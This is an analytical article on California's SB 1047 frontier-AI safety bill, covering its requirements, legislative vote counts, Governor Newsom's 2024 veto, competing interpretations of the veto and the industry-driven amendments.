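# Wide legislative majorities and the governor's veto: what California's SB 1047 shows about governments' will to restrain frontier AI

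## What happened to SB 1047, and what could it be evidence of?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both chambers of the legislature gave it final approval by wide margins in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, and it never became law.

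The bill mattered outside California because so much of the AI industry works there. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Congress had passed no similar law, and Wiener said he probably would not have proposed the bill if it had, according to the California politics news site CalMatters. He said the aim was to put into law the safety testing that companies had already promised to President Biden and foreign leaders. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it.

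California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and the governor vetoed it. Observers can draw quite different conclusions from this about whether governments will restrain frontier AI developers, depending largely on what the bill would have done and how California makes law.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied mainly to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the thresholds for operations each year. The statute fixed the dollar thresholds, apart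 from inflation adjustments, so the agency could not have extended the law to models that cost less to train.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

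Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including those that might arise after someone modified the model, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown duty would have covered training runs and copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

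Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. That prohibition was the bill's most direct restraint on companies. Much of the rest was procedural. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up most of the safeguards as a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

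The bill also required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to notify the attorney general of a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

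Employees and contractors could take their concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill because it also covered warnings about models below the thresholds, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million floor, those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier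 Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect, and the governor would have appointed five of the nine, subject to Senate confirmation. The bill also provided for plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing service, if the legislature later funded them.

All this describes the bill after the amendments of August 2024, which among other things dropped a planned Frontier Model Division.

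### How the bill moved through the legislature

According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a California bill goes through committees and then a full vote in its author's chamber, and repeats those steps in the other chamber. SB 1047 passed three committees in each chamber. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page records no votes against it in the three Senate committees or in the Assembly's privacy committee. The Assembly's judiciary committee later passed it 9–1 on 2 July, and the Assembly's appropriations committee passed it 11–3 on 15 August.

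To pass a chamber, a bill needs votes from a majority of all members, not just of those voting (41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate), so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first must approve the changes in a concurrence vote. The Assembly amended SB 1047, so the Senate voted on it twice.

| Date (2024) | Step | Ayes | Noes | Ayes needed |
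|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32 | 1 | 21 of 40 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the amended bill | 48 | 16 | 41 of 80 |
| 29 August | Senate concurs in the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 | 21 of 40 |
| 29 September | Governor vetoes the bill | – | – | – |

The Assembly count comes from the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists all 16 opponents by name. Some press reports, including CalMatters's, gave the count as 48–15. FastDemocracy lists another 15 Assembly members as not voting. The two Senate counts also come from FastDemocracy, which cites the relevant pages of the Senate's journal.

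Under Article IV of the state constitution (California State Assembly, *Constitution of the State of California*, 2017), the governor can sign a bill that both chambers have passed, veto it by returning it with his objections, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without his signature. Newsom therefore could not have stopped SB 1047 by ignoring it. For bills that the legislature passes shortly before the end of its two-year session, the governor's deadline is 30 September. SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on Sunday, 29 September (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024), one day before the deadline.

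The legislature could still have enacted the bill by overriding the veto with the votes of two-thirds of all members in each chamber. It had 60 days to do so, not counting joint recesses (California State Assembly, 2024), but it never tried.

### Three readings of the veto

On the unwillingness reading, the veto is a sign that governments in general will not restrain AI developers. California in 2024 looked like a favourable place for such a law. The bill had more votes than it needed, its author said it would write into law promises that companies had already made, and the governor said he shared the author's concern about catastrophe. The argument is that a bill that fails under those conditions will fail in most other places too, because every government wants the investment that AI brings and fears losing it to a rival.

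Some reactions came close to this view. thevergetoday's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* carried a statement complaining that AI companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and pointing to the paralysis of Congress. Wiener had said in August that Congress was paralysed and, apart from banning TikTok, had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s. Both remarks concern the United States, chiefly Congress, and are much narrower than a claim about governments everywhere.

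The veto-player reading explains the bill's failure by the rules of lawmaking. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. In the final votes, 78 legislators supported SB 1047 and 25 opposed it, so on this reading the state was willing to act and one official stopped the bill. Opponents who had lost in both chambers needed to persuade only the governor. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a response from Economic Security California Action, one of the outside groups that sponsored the bill, leaned towards this reading by setting the governor's decision against the wishes of the public. The claim that lobbying moved the governor needs separate evidence.

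In a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) promised to keep working for AI safety legislation. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought no government would ever act.

On the bill-specific reading, which Newsom himself held, the veto was a judgment on one bill's design and is little evidence about the will to regulate. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and that he would work with the legislature on another law. By his own account, he had signed over a dozen other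 AI bills in the previous 30 days. He described those as covering specific, known risks, though, and a governor who is willing to regulate deepfakes may not be willing to put duties on the developers of frontier models.

Opponents of the bill spoke in similar terms. In a statement from CalChamber (2024), Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said SB 1047 had "missed the mark". Meta called the bill well intended but not ready to become law. Such statements are weak evidence about motives, since a company that wanted no regulation at all would have had good reason to say the same. The sponsors also had an interest in presenting the defeat as one man's decision.

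The readings partly overlap. Newsom could have sincerely disliked the bill's design and formed that opinion partly by listening to the companies, and a legislature can be willing to pass a modest law but not a strict one. The readings still lead to different predictions about what would happen next. The predictions below are inferences from each reading, and neither Newsom nor the bill's sponsors set them out in this form.

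| Later event | Unwillingness reading | Veto-player reading | Bill-specific reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | No serious attempt, because support was shallow | An attempt only if two-thirds is in reach and members will defy the governor | No attempt, because legislators prefer to write a better bill |
| Later California bills | They fail, or pass without real duties | They pass in whatever form the governor will accept | They pass once they answer his stated objections |
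| Other states | Similar refusals, whoever holds office | Results vary with the person who holds the veto | Results vary with the design of the bill |
| The governor comes to favour stronger rules | Little follows, because others resist in his place | The law changes soon, with much the same legislature | He can sign a better-designed bill without changing his mind; support for the old design would need new evidence about the technology |

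The legislature's decision not to override the veto is the least useful evidence for choosing between the readings, since it is consistent with all of them. Later California bills can be more useful, depending on which provisions survive. Newsom's main stated complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost. If he later signed a law that kept a size threshold but dropped the audits or the heavy penalties, that would fit poorly with his complaint and rather better with the wishes of the companies that would have borne those burdens. A law built around risky uses would support his own account.

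People who see the veto as evidence that governments are unwilling to restrain frontier AI can also dismiss each new law as too weak to count. They need a fixed standard for which laws count. A reasonable standard is that a law must require developers to do something they could otherwise decline to do, and must let a public official penalise them if they fail.

Other states are useful comparisons because their governors differ but face many of the same companies. They are not independent trials, however, because legislators copy one another's bills, and a governor elsewhere who received a bill like SB 1047 after September 2024 would have known about Newsom's veto and his reasons for it.

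If Newsom changed his mind, that would come closest to a controlled comparison, because the state, the constitution and many of the legislators would be the same. But AI systems and public opinion might have changed too, and those changes could explain a new law as much as his change of mind.

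## How much do the large majorities say about what legislators wanted?

The veto-player reading holds only if California's legislature was willing to restrain frontier AI developers. The bill's supporters took the large majorities as proof that it was. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice called the floor votes in both houses bipartisan and said they showed that lawmakers understood "exactly what is at stake".

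However, California legislators vote aye on almost everything, and many avoid voting no even on bills they dislike. A three-to-one majority can be ordinary there, though it would be remarkable in Congress. The totals are therefore less useful than knowing who did not vote and what legislators could have lost by voting aye.

### How the votes divided

The California State Assembly's journal lists members' names without their parties, so the party figures below come from sorting the names. They match CalMatters' count of 62 Democrats among the 79 sitting Assembly members in autumn 2024.

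| Vote (2024) | Ayes | Noes | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| Assembly Democrats (62) | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Assembly Republicans (17) | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Senate, 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The bill's bipartisan majority of 48 in the Assembly consisted of 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The other 16 of the chamber's 62 Democrats, about a quarter of the caucus, did not vote for it. Seven of them voted no: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia.

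Of the nine Democrats who did not vote, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega were on sick leave. Ortega had supported the bill in committee in June, so at least one supporter was missing from the count. The other seven Democrats and the six Republicans who did not vote had all answered the roll call that morning. All 13 are recorded as voting aye on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047 in the journal, both of which passed 77–0.

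That does not quite prove that they were at their desks when the vote on SB 1047 opened. KQED has reported that Assembly members can change a vote afterwards if the result stays the same, and they can also add one. An older Associated Press analysis, carried by KQED, found 5,000 such changes and additions in one year's session. But a member who had only stepped out could have added a vote on SB 1047 later, and none of the 13 did, so most of them probably chose not to vote.

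FastDemocracy gives only totals for the Senate, not names, so its record doesn't show whether the 29 August vote split along party lines. Democrats held 31 of the 40 seats that autumn, so a party-line vote with one Democrat missing would have produced exactly the 30–9 result. Wiener's office called that vote bipartisan too, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. If it was, at least one Republican voted yes and at least one Democrat voted no.

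The Senate's vote on SB 1047 went from 32–1 in May to 30–9 in August. Opposition grew, but the number of ayes, which is all that counts towards passage, fell by only two. The main change was apparently that senators who had not voted in May came out against the bill. Only eight senators had not voted aye in May, so at least one of the nine who voted no in August had switched from yes. The other eight could all have been senators who never supported the bill.

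The committee votes fit this account. The Senate's appropriations committee approved the bill 5–0 on 16 May, with all five ayes coming from Democrats and both Republicans not voting, according to *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) from the legislative tracking site Open States. In the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June, Open States recorded eight ayes, none from Republicans. The committee's three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, did not vote. All three voted no on the floor in August, as did Irwin, a Democrat who had voted yes in that committee. Her change was a loss of support, while the Republicans' no votes may only have expressed doubts they already had.

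Opposition hardened even though the August amendments had removed parts of the bill that companies disliked. Some members may have needed time to form a view of an unfamiliar subject. By late August they had also heard far more from the bill's opponents than in the spring.

Wiener's office published slightly different counts, 49–15 for the Assembly and 29–9 for the Senate. A late switch by one member could explain the Assembly figure, but the journal records no vote change for SB 1047, though it does record one for another bill that day. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.

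### How rarely California legislators vote no

In April 2024 CalMatters (2024) and CBS News published an analysis of more than a million votes that sitting legislators had cast since 2017. The data came from Digital Democracy, a CalMatters database that draws on the legislature's bill-tracking site. The journalists counted committee and floor votes but left out routine resolutions. They found that Democrats voted "no" on average less than 1 per cent of the time, and that 38 of the 94 Democrats had voted "no" 20 times or fewer, despite having thousands of opportunities. Republicans, who are heavily outnumbered, voted "no" 21 per cent of the time.

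CalMatters (2024) repeated the analysis in October, after the session that considered SB 1047 had ended. Over the two years, Democrats had about 4,800 chances each to vote, and they voted against bills less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Forty-seven of the 120 legislators cast fewer than ten no votes. Using the same database, LAist reported that in a later year the average Democrat cast fewer than nine no votes in about 2,200 chances.

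Members who dislike a bill more often decline to vote than vote no. People in the Capitol call this "laying off" the bill. The legislature's site lists these members as "no vote recorded", a label it also uses for absences and conflicts of interest, so nobody can say precisely how many of these entries reflect opposition. In the April analysis, Democrats had no vote recorded 4.5 per cent of the time and Republicans about 12 per cent. Declining to vote can still kill a bill, and at least 15 died in 2023 because too few members voted aye, not because members voted them down. One of them, on warnings to convicted fentanyl dealers, had 22 cosponsors from both parties but died in a Senate committee when four Democrats, including Wiener, did not vote.

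Legislators gave CalMatters several reasons for not voting instead of voting no. It spares the feelings of the colleague who wrote the bill, and it gives interest groups no opposing vote to hold against them. Bill Essayli, a Republican Assembly member, called not voting "a polite 'no'" and said that Democrats punish members of both parties for voting no. In 2023 Democrats briefly took a committee assignment from Bains after she cast the only Democratic vote against a Newsom bill on petrol prices. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic member, said that not voting also lets members claim years later that they were out of the room, and that some use it to invite the bill's author to offer them something.

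McCarty, one of the seven Democrats who opposed SB 1047, dismissed the matter as "a non issue", since a bill either passes or does not. That is true of the outcome, but the tally is a weaker guide to members' views. When members express doubt by not voting instead of voting no, the tallies are lopsided even on bills that many of them do not much like.

By these standards the Assembly vote on SB 1047 was unusually divided. The table compares it with the averages from the April analysis.

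| Group | Usual share voting no | Voting no on SB 1047 | Usual share not voting | Not voting on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | under 1% | 11% (7 of 62) | 4.5% | 15% (9 of 62) |
| Republicans | 21% | 53% (9 of 17) | about 12% | 35% (6 of 17) |

The averages mix both chambers and include many uncontroversial bills, so we would expect any bill that made the news to differ from them somewhat. But SB 1047 also stands out from other bills that Republicans opposed on the same day. The journal shows that a transport bill, SB 1216, passed 54–18 and a housing bill, AB 1840, passed 53–18, each with a single Democrat voting no. At the rate for the 2023–24 session, 62 Democrats would cast about one no vote for every three bills, but they cast seven on SB 1047.

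The no votes are therefore the most informative on the roll. McCarty cast nine in 2024, out of more than 2,500 opportunities, and one was against SB 1047. Many of the ayes are much less informative. Mike Fong voted for SB 1047, but by October 2024 he had voted aye 9,389 times since joining the Assembly and had never voted no on a bill. Pilar Schiavo and Speaker Robert Rivas also voted for it. When CalMatters looked in April, Schiavo had never voted no, and Rivas had done so nine times in 12,308 votes.

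The Assembly passed another of Wiener's bills, SB 966, by 70–0 on the same afternoon as SB 1047. The bill concerned the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, and Newsom vetoed it a day before he vetoed SB 1047. Its wider margin could mean that fewer members had a reason to depart from their usual aye vote. That is at least as likely as members wanting it much more than SB 1047.

### Voting for a bill that the governor may stop

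Legislators may vote aye out of habit or courtesy, but a possible veto adds a more strategic reason. They may vote to be seen on one side, whether or not they want or expect the bill to become law. Political scientists call this position-taking. David Mayhew set out the idea in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), where he argued that members of Congress gain support by making statements and casting votes that their constituents like, even if nothing comes of them.

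Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, applied similar reasoning to Sacramento. He told CalMatters that legislators are "happy to let the governor be the naysayer", since the bill then dies without them having to vote against it. He was explaining why the legislature generally doesn't override vetoes, and did not say that members had voted for SB 1047 hoping for a veto. The wider record from 2024 fits his remark. Newsom vetoed 189 bills that year, over seven times as many as the legislature voted down, according to the Santa Barbara Independent, and about 90 per cent of the vetoed bills had passed both chambers with two-thirds support.

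Consider a member who privately thinks the bill would do harm but whose supporters want an aye. Let *b* be what the member gains by pleasing them and *c* the loss if the bill becomes law. The loss counts against the aye only if this one vote decides whether the bill passes, which has probability *q*, and if the governor then lets it become law, which has probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of a veto. Voting aye pays when

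*b* > *q* × (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If a veto is certain, the right-hand side is zero and the member loses nothing by voting aye. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the loss would be ten times the gain, the vote has a 5 per cent chance of being decisive, and a veto has a 50 per cent chance. The expected loss is then a quarter of the gain, so the member votes aye. With no chance of a veto, the expected loss would be half the gain, and the member would still vote aye. If the vote were certain to be decisive and the chance of a veto were still 50 per cent, the expected loss would be five times the gain, and the member would vote no or not vote at all.

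A possible veto makes it less risky for legislators to support a bill they don't want, but a comfortable majority can remove most of that risk by itself. SB 1047 had seven more ayes in the Assembly than it needed. A member who expected that margin could have voted either way with little fear of deciding the outcome.

Legislators who voted for SB 1047 in the hope that Newsom would veto it could not have counted on him to do so. When the bill cleared the legislature, CalMatters reported that his intentions were unclear. In May he had said that California must respond to calls for regulation but avoid overregulating, which left him room to sign or veto the bill. He vetoed about 16 per cent of the bills that reached him that year, though the risk for SB 1047 was plainly higher.

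It is also not obvious that voting aye was the popular position. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, said in the press release on the Assembly vote that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill. Members who cared mainly about public opinion therefore had a reason to vote aye, while those who cared more about the technology companies had a reason to vote no, or not to vote and so avoid offending either side. Because position-taking can explain some votes on each side, it gives only limited support to the claim that the ayes in particular didn't reflect what members wanted.

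A legislature controlled by one party may pass a popular bill so that a governor of the other party suffers politically for vetoing it. This common motive was largely missing for SB 1047, because Newsom belonged to the same party as the majorities in both chambers, and legislators who want a governor to sign their other bills have little reason to embarrass him.

### How far the margin should change an observer's mind

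Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, lets us consider habit and strategy together. Suppose the legislature was either committed or deferential. In a committed legislature, most members who vote aye want the bill to become law. In a deferential one, most vote aye from habit or courtesy and leave the decision to the governor. The evidence favours commitment only to the extent that a committed legislature was more likely than a deferential one to produce it.

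The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. An observer starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely. A committed legislature would pass the bill by a wide margin 95 per cent of the time, and a deferential one 85 per cent of the time, because nearly everything that comes to a vote in Sacramento passes easily. After seeing the wide margin, the observer should put the probability of commitment at

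0.95 × 0.5 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

The wide majorities raise the observer's probability of commitment from 50 per cent to 53. A narrow result or a defeat would have moved it much further, down to 25 per cent, because on the same assumptions such a result had a 5 per cent chance under commitment and a 15 per cent chance under deference.

### The case for taking the ayes seriously

This calculation treats SB 1047 like any other bill, but members had reasons to treat it differently. Its opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who advised President Biden. Eight members of Congress from California publicly asked Newsom to veto it before the Assembly voted. Opponents argued that the cost of compliance would hurt startups and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source tools. Legislators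 who voted for the bill after hearing these objections were not just following a routine.

Legislators could also have easily avoided taking a side by not voting, as they do on other bills that would make them enemies. If seven more members had done this instead of voting aye, the bill would still have passed with exactly the 41 votes it needed, though an eighth would have defeated it. Instead, 46 Democrats voted for a measure that some of the state's largest companies were asking them to stop. The seven Democratic noes strengthen this point, since they show that members felt able to break with their party on this bill. If no Democrat had dissented, an observer couldn't tell whether members agreed with the bill or felt unable to oppose it.

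Before the floor votes, the appropriations committee in each chamber put the bill on the suspense file, a holding list where costly bills often die without a floor vote, and later released it. Leaders who wanted to avoid a fight with the technology industry could have quietly let the bill die there, with much less political risk to their members than a roll call. Its release is arguably better evidence of support among the leadership than the final margins are.

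Bengio and fellow AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the bill, and former OpenAI employees spoke for it. Their standing made an aye vote easier to defend to colleagues and constituents. Still, a member who only wanted to avoid controversy would not have chosen either side.

The observer in the example can account for the opposition by changing the likelihoods. Suppose that, with opponents this powerful, a committed legislature would still have produced a wide majority 80 per cent of the time, but a deferential one only 40 per cent of the time, because members without strong views would have stayed silent. The probability that the legislature was committed then rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, instead of to 53 per cent. If many deferential members expected a veto, they had less reason to stay silent, and a deferential legislature might have produced a wide majority 60 per cent of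 the time. The probability of commitment would then be 57 per cent.

| Starting belief in commitment | After a wide margin on a routine bill | After a wide margin against powerful opponents | The same, if many members expected a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 57% |
| 30% | 32% | 46% | 36% |

These likelihoods are not based on data, and someone who knew the members well could defend different ones. The ordering is more robust than the figures. A contested vote is better evidence of commitment than a routine one, but it is weaker evidence if legislators expected a veto. With any plausible figures, an observer who began with serious doubts about the legislature should still have some after seeing the 48–16 vote.

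The two kinds of legislature are also a simplification, since the 46 Democrats may not all have had the same motive. A group who cared about the bill could have written it, steered it through committee and argued for it on the floor, while a larger number followed their lead. Such a majority could pass a law but might not be willing to give up much to defend it, and a roll call doesn't show which members belonged to which group.

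The Assembly's votes were also for the bill as it stood on 28 August, after several rounds of amendment. They are evidence that a majority would accept that version, but they do not show whether the Assembly would have passed the bill the Senate had approved in May.

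## Had opponents already weakened the bill before it reached the governor?

The bill that the Assembly passed on 28 August 2024 was weaker in several respects than the one its committees had approved in June and July. On 15 August Wiener accepted a long list of amendments, many of which technology companies had asked for. Some of the amendments reduced the state's power to punish AI developers. If legislators gave way to the industry before Newsom did, the contrast between a willing legislature and the governor who vetoed the bill is smaller.

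### The committee that could hold the bill

The last committee to consider SB 1047 was Assembly Appropriations, which examines bills that would cost the state money. It put the bill on its suspense file on 7 August and decided all the bills on that list on 15 August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024) lists the outcomes for more than 300 measures but gives no reasons. The committee held roughly three in ten, which ended their chances for the session. These included two other AI bills, one on a research hub and one on AI-generated images, and three of Wiener's 12 bills. The entry for SB 1047 was "Do pass as amended".

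FastDemocracy gives the committee's vote as 11–3. That tally is weak evidence about SB 1047 in particular, because LegiPlex, another bill-tracking site, shows a different bill leaving the same committee by 11–3 that day. The Assembly formally inserted the amendments on 19 August, four days after the committee approved them, and amended the bill again on 22 August.

The committee could stop the bill without giving a reason, so it was an obvious place to ask for changes. Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops frontier models, asked for some on 23 July in a letter to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, copied to Wiener. Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would support it if legislators made all the changes it proposed. If "the final committee" agreed to only some of them, the company might or might not support the result.

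The committee's one-line result does not show whether it would have held SB 1047 without the amendments. The bill's sponsors described the amendments as Wiener's own. But Wiener knew that the committee held many bills, so he had good reason to make concessions before it voted. The committee could therefore have influenced the bill without threatening to hold it.

### The main amendments

Calvin's public summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, goes through the changes one at a time. His organisation sponsored the bill, so he had an interest in presenting them as clarifications. Anthropic's letter is a useful check because it lists what one large developer wanted before the committee acted.

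The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in the spring would have created the Frontier Model Division, a state office whose duties included reviewing developers' annual certification reports. Anthropic wanted legislators to drop the office from the bill. The company argued that the office would have a broad but vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models, and that it might harm startups or slow innovation, depending on its political agenda.

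Wiener removed the Division but moved three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. The audit provisions also became stricter, because the agency's rules would have been binding, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance to auditors. Ari Kagan, an AI entrepreneur whom CalMatters described as a cosponsor, said that losing the Division weakened the bill, though he still supported it.

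The earlier text, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* reproduces, required developers to certify their compliance to the Division under penalty of perjury, a crime. The amended bill instead required a signed statement of compliance to the attorney general. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that only civil penalties remained for false statements to the authorities. Anthropic had also asked for this change, but listed it among its minor requests.

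Before August, the bill required a developer's testing to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Afterwards, it required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new standard concerned the developer's conduct rather than its confidence in the result, so a company could have met it by testing as carefully as a reasonable developer would, even if it remained quite unsure that its model was safe.

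Legislators had already loosened the standard once that year. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that the original bill exempted developers from some duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had hazardous capabilities, and that an earlier amendment had changed this wording to "provide reasonable assurance".

The August version also listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously it investigated and managed risks. Anthropic had asked for the first consideration, but only for cases where a catastrophe had occurred.

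The ban on releasing dangerous models also changed. The earlier text forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), says "will cause or materially enable". A regulator would have found this harder to show, because a model may be capable of helping with an attack that nobody is likely to carry out. Calvin said "materially" followed an ordinary legal principle, so a developer would not be responsible if its model had given the attacker no real help.

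Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could sue for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. The amended bill allowed the largest civil penalties on developers only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that the state's remedy for most other violations by developers was an injunction, a court order to comply.

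Anthropic proposed that the state should still be able to act before any harm if a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol, or lied about it. The amended bill was arguably softer on this point, because before any harm the attorney general could have sought a court order against a developer that never wrote a protocol, but not the largest penalties. But it was stricter in another way, because injunctions remained available for every duty, including those that Anthropic wanted to leave to the companies.

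Open-source developers had worried about who would be responsible for modified versions of the models they released. The amendments introduced a permanent $10 million minimum, and anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning a covered model would not become its developer. The amendments also made clear that earlier users' spending would not count towards a later user's total.

Anthropic had suggested a threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $100 million, this equals the final bill's threshold. For one that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million, so the final bill would have covered many more modified versions of the most expensive models than Anthropic's proposal.

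Anthropic made other requests, with mixed results:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Remove a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Rule removed |
| Stop requiring developers to specify all their tests before training | Records of specific tests required before release instead |
| Stop requiring tests that outsiders can repeat exactly | Requirement still there |
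| Replace deletion of a model's weights, as a court remedy, with secure storage | No explicit mention of deletion |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Still 72 hours |
| Remove checks on large cloud customers | Checks still there |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the safety protocol | Protection still broad, with simpler rules for contractors |
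| Delete the catch-all category of comparable harms | Category still there |

### Who was satisfied

In a statement quoted in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the main concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". He added that he had already made significant changes for open-source developers.

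Anthropic became somewhat more favourable to the bill after it was amended. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was "halfway" between its own proposal and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. CalMatters later listed the company among the bill's supporters, but Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in its letter.

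Most of the other large opponents, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Y Combinator, still opposed the bill when it cleared the legislature. Meta had told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" and rely on standards that did not exist, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After the final vote, the company still said the bill broke with California's tradition of open-source innovation, despite the new $10 million threshold.

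Other critics had objected to much more than the details Wiener changed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. CalChamber (2024) reported letters of opposition the following week from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses and from the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. CalChamber, which led a business coalition against the bill, still opposed it at the time of the veto.

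The amendments largely failed to win over the bill's opponents, but they may have been meant to win votes in the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass there. An undecided member could have said that Wiener had listened to the companies, even if most of them were not satisfied.

It is also hard to say how much the opponents weakened the bill. The changes are easiest to trace to Anthropic, which was offering support in return, whereas Meta and Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill as a whole. But without their campaign, Wiener would have needed an ally in the industry less, and Anthropic's offer might have mattered less to him.

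### Were these ordinary improvements?

Bills normally change in committee, and a supporter of SB 1047 could say that the August amendments corrected its faults without touching its main duties. A good deal of evidence supports this. The amended bill would still have required developers to have a safety protocol, a means of shutting models down and an annual audit, and it would still have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. A later California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill by much the same duties. Anthropic evidently did not think it had removed everything it disliked, because when it endorsed a successor bill the next year, it wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" the 2024 effort.

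Some amendments also made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, instead of only sending full copies to the Division. The first annual audits moved from 2028 to 2026, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could have faced civil penalties. The amendments also narrowed an exception for harm from publicly accessible information, so that a developer could not rely on it merely because an expert could have pieced the information together from obscure papers. In June, the California State Assembly's privacy committee had also considered amendments that its staff said would "clarify and strengthen" the bill.

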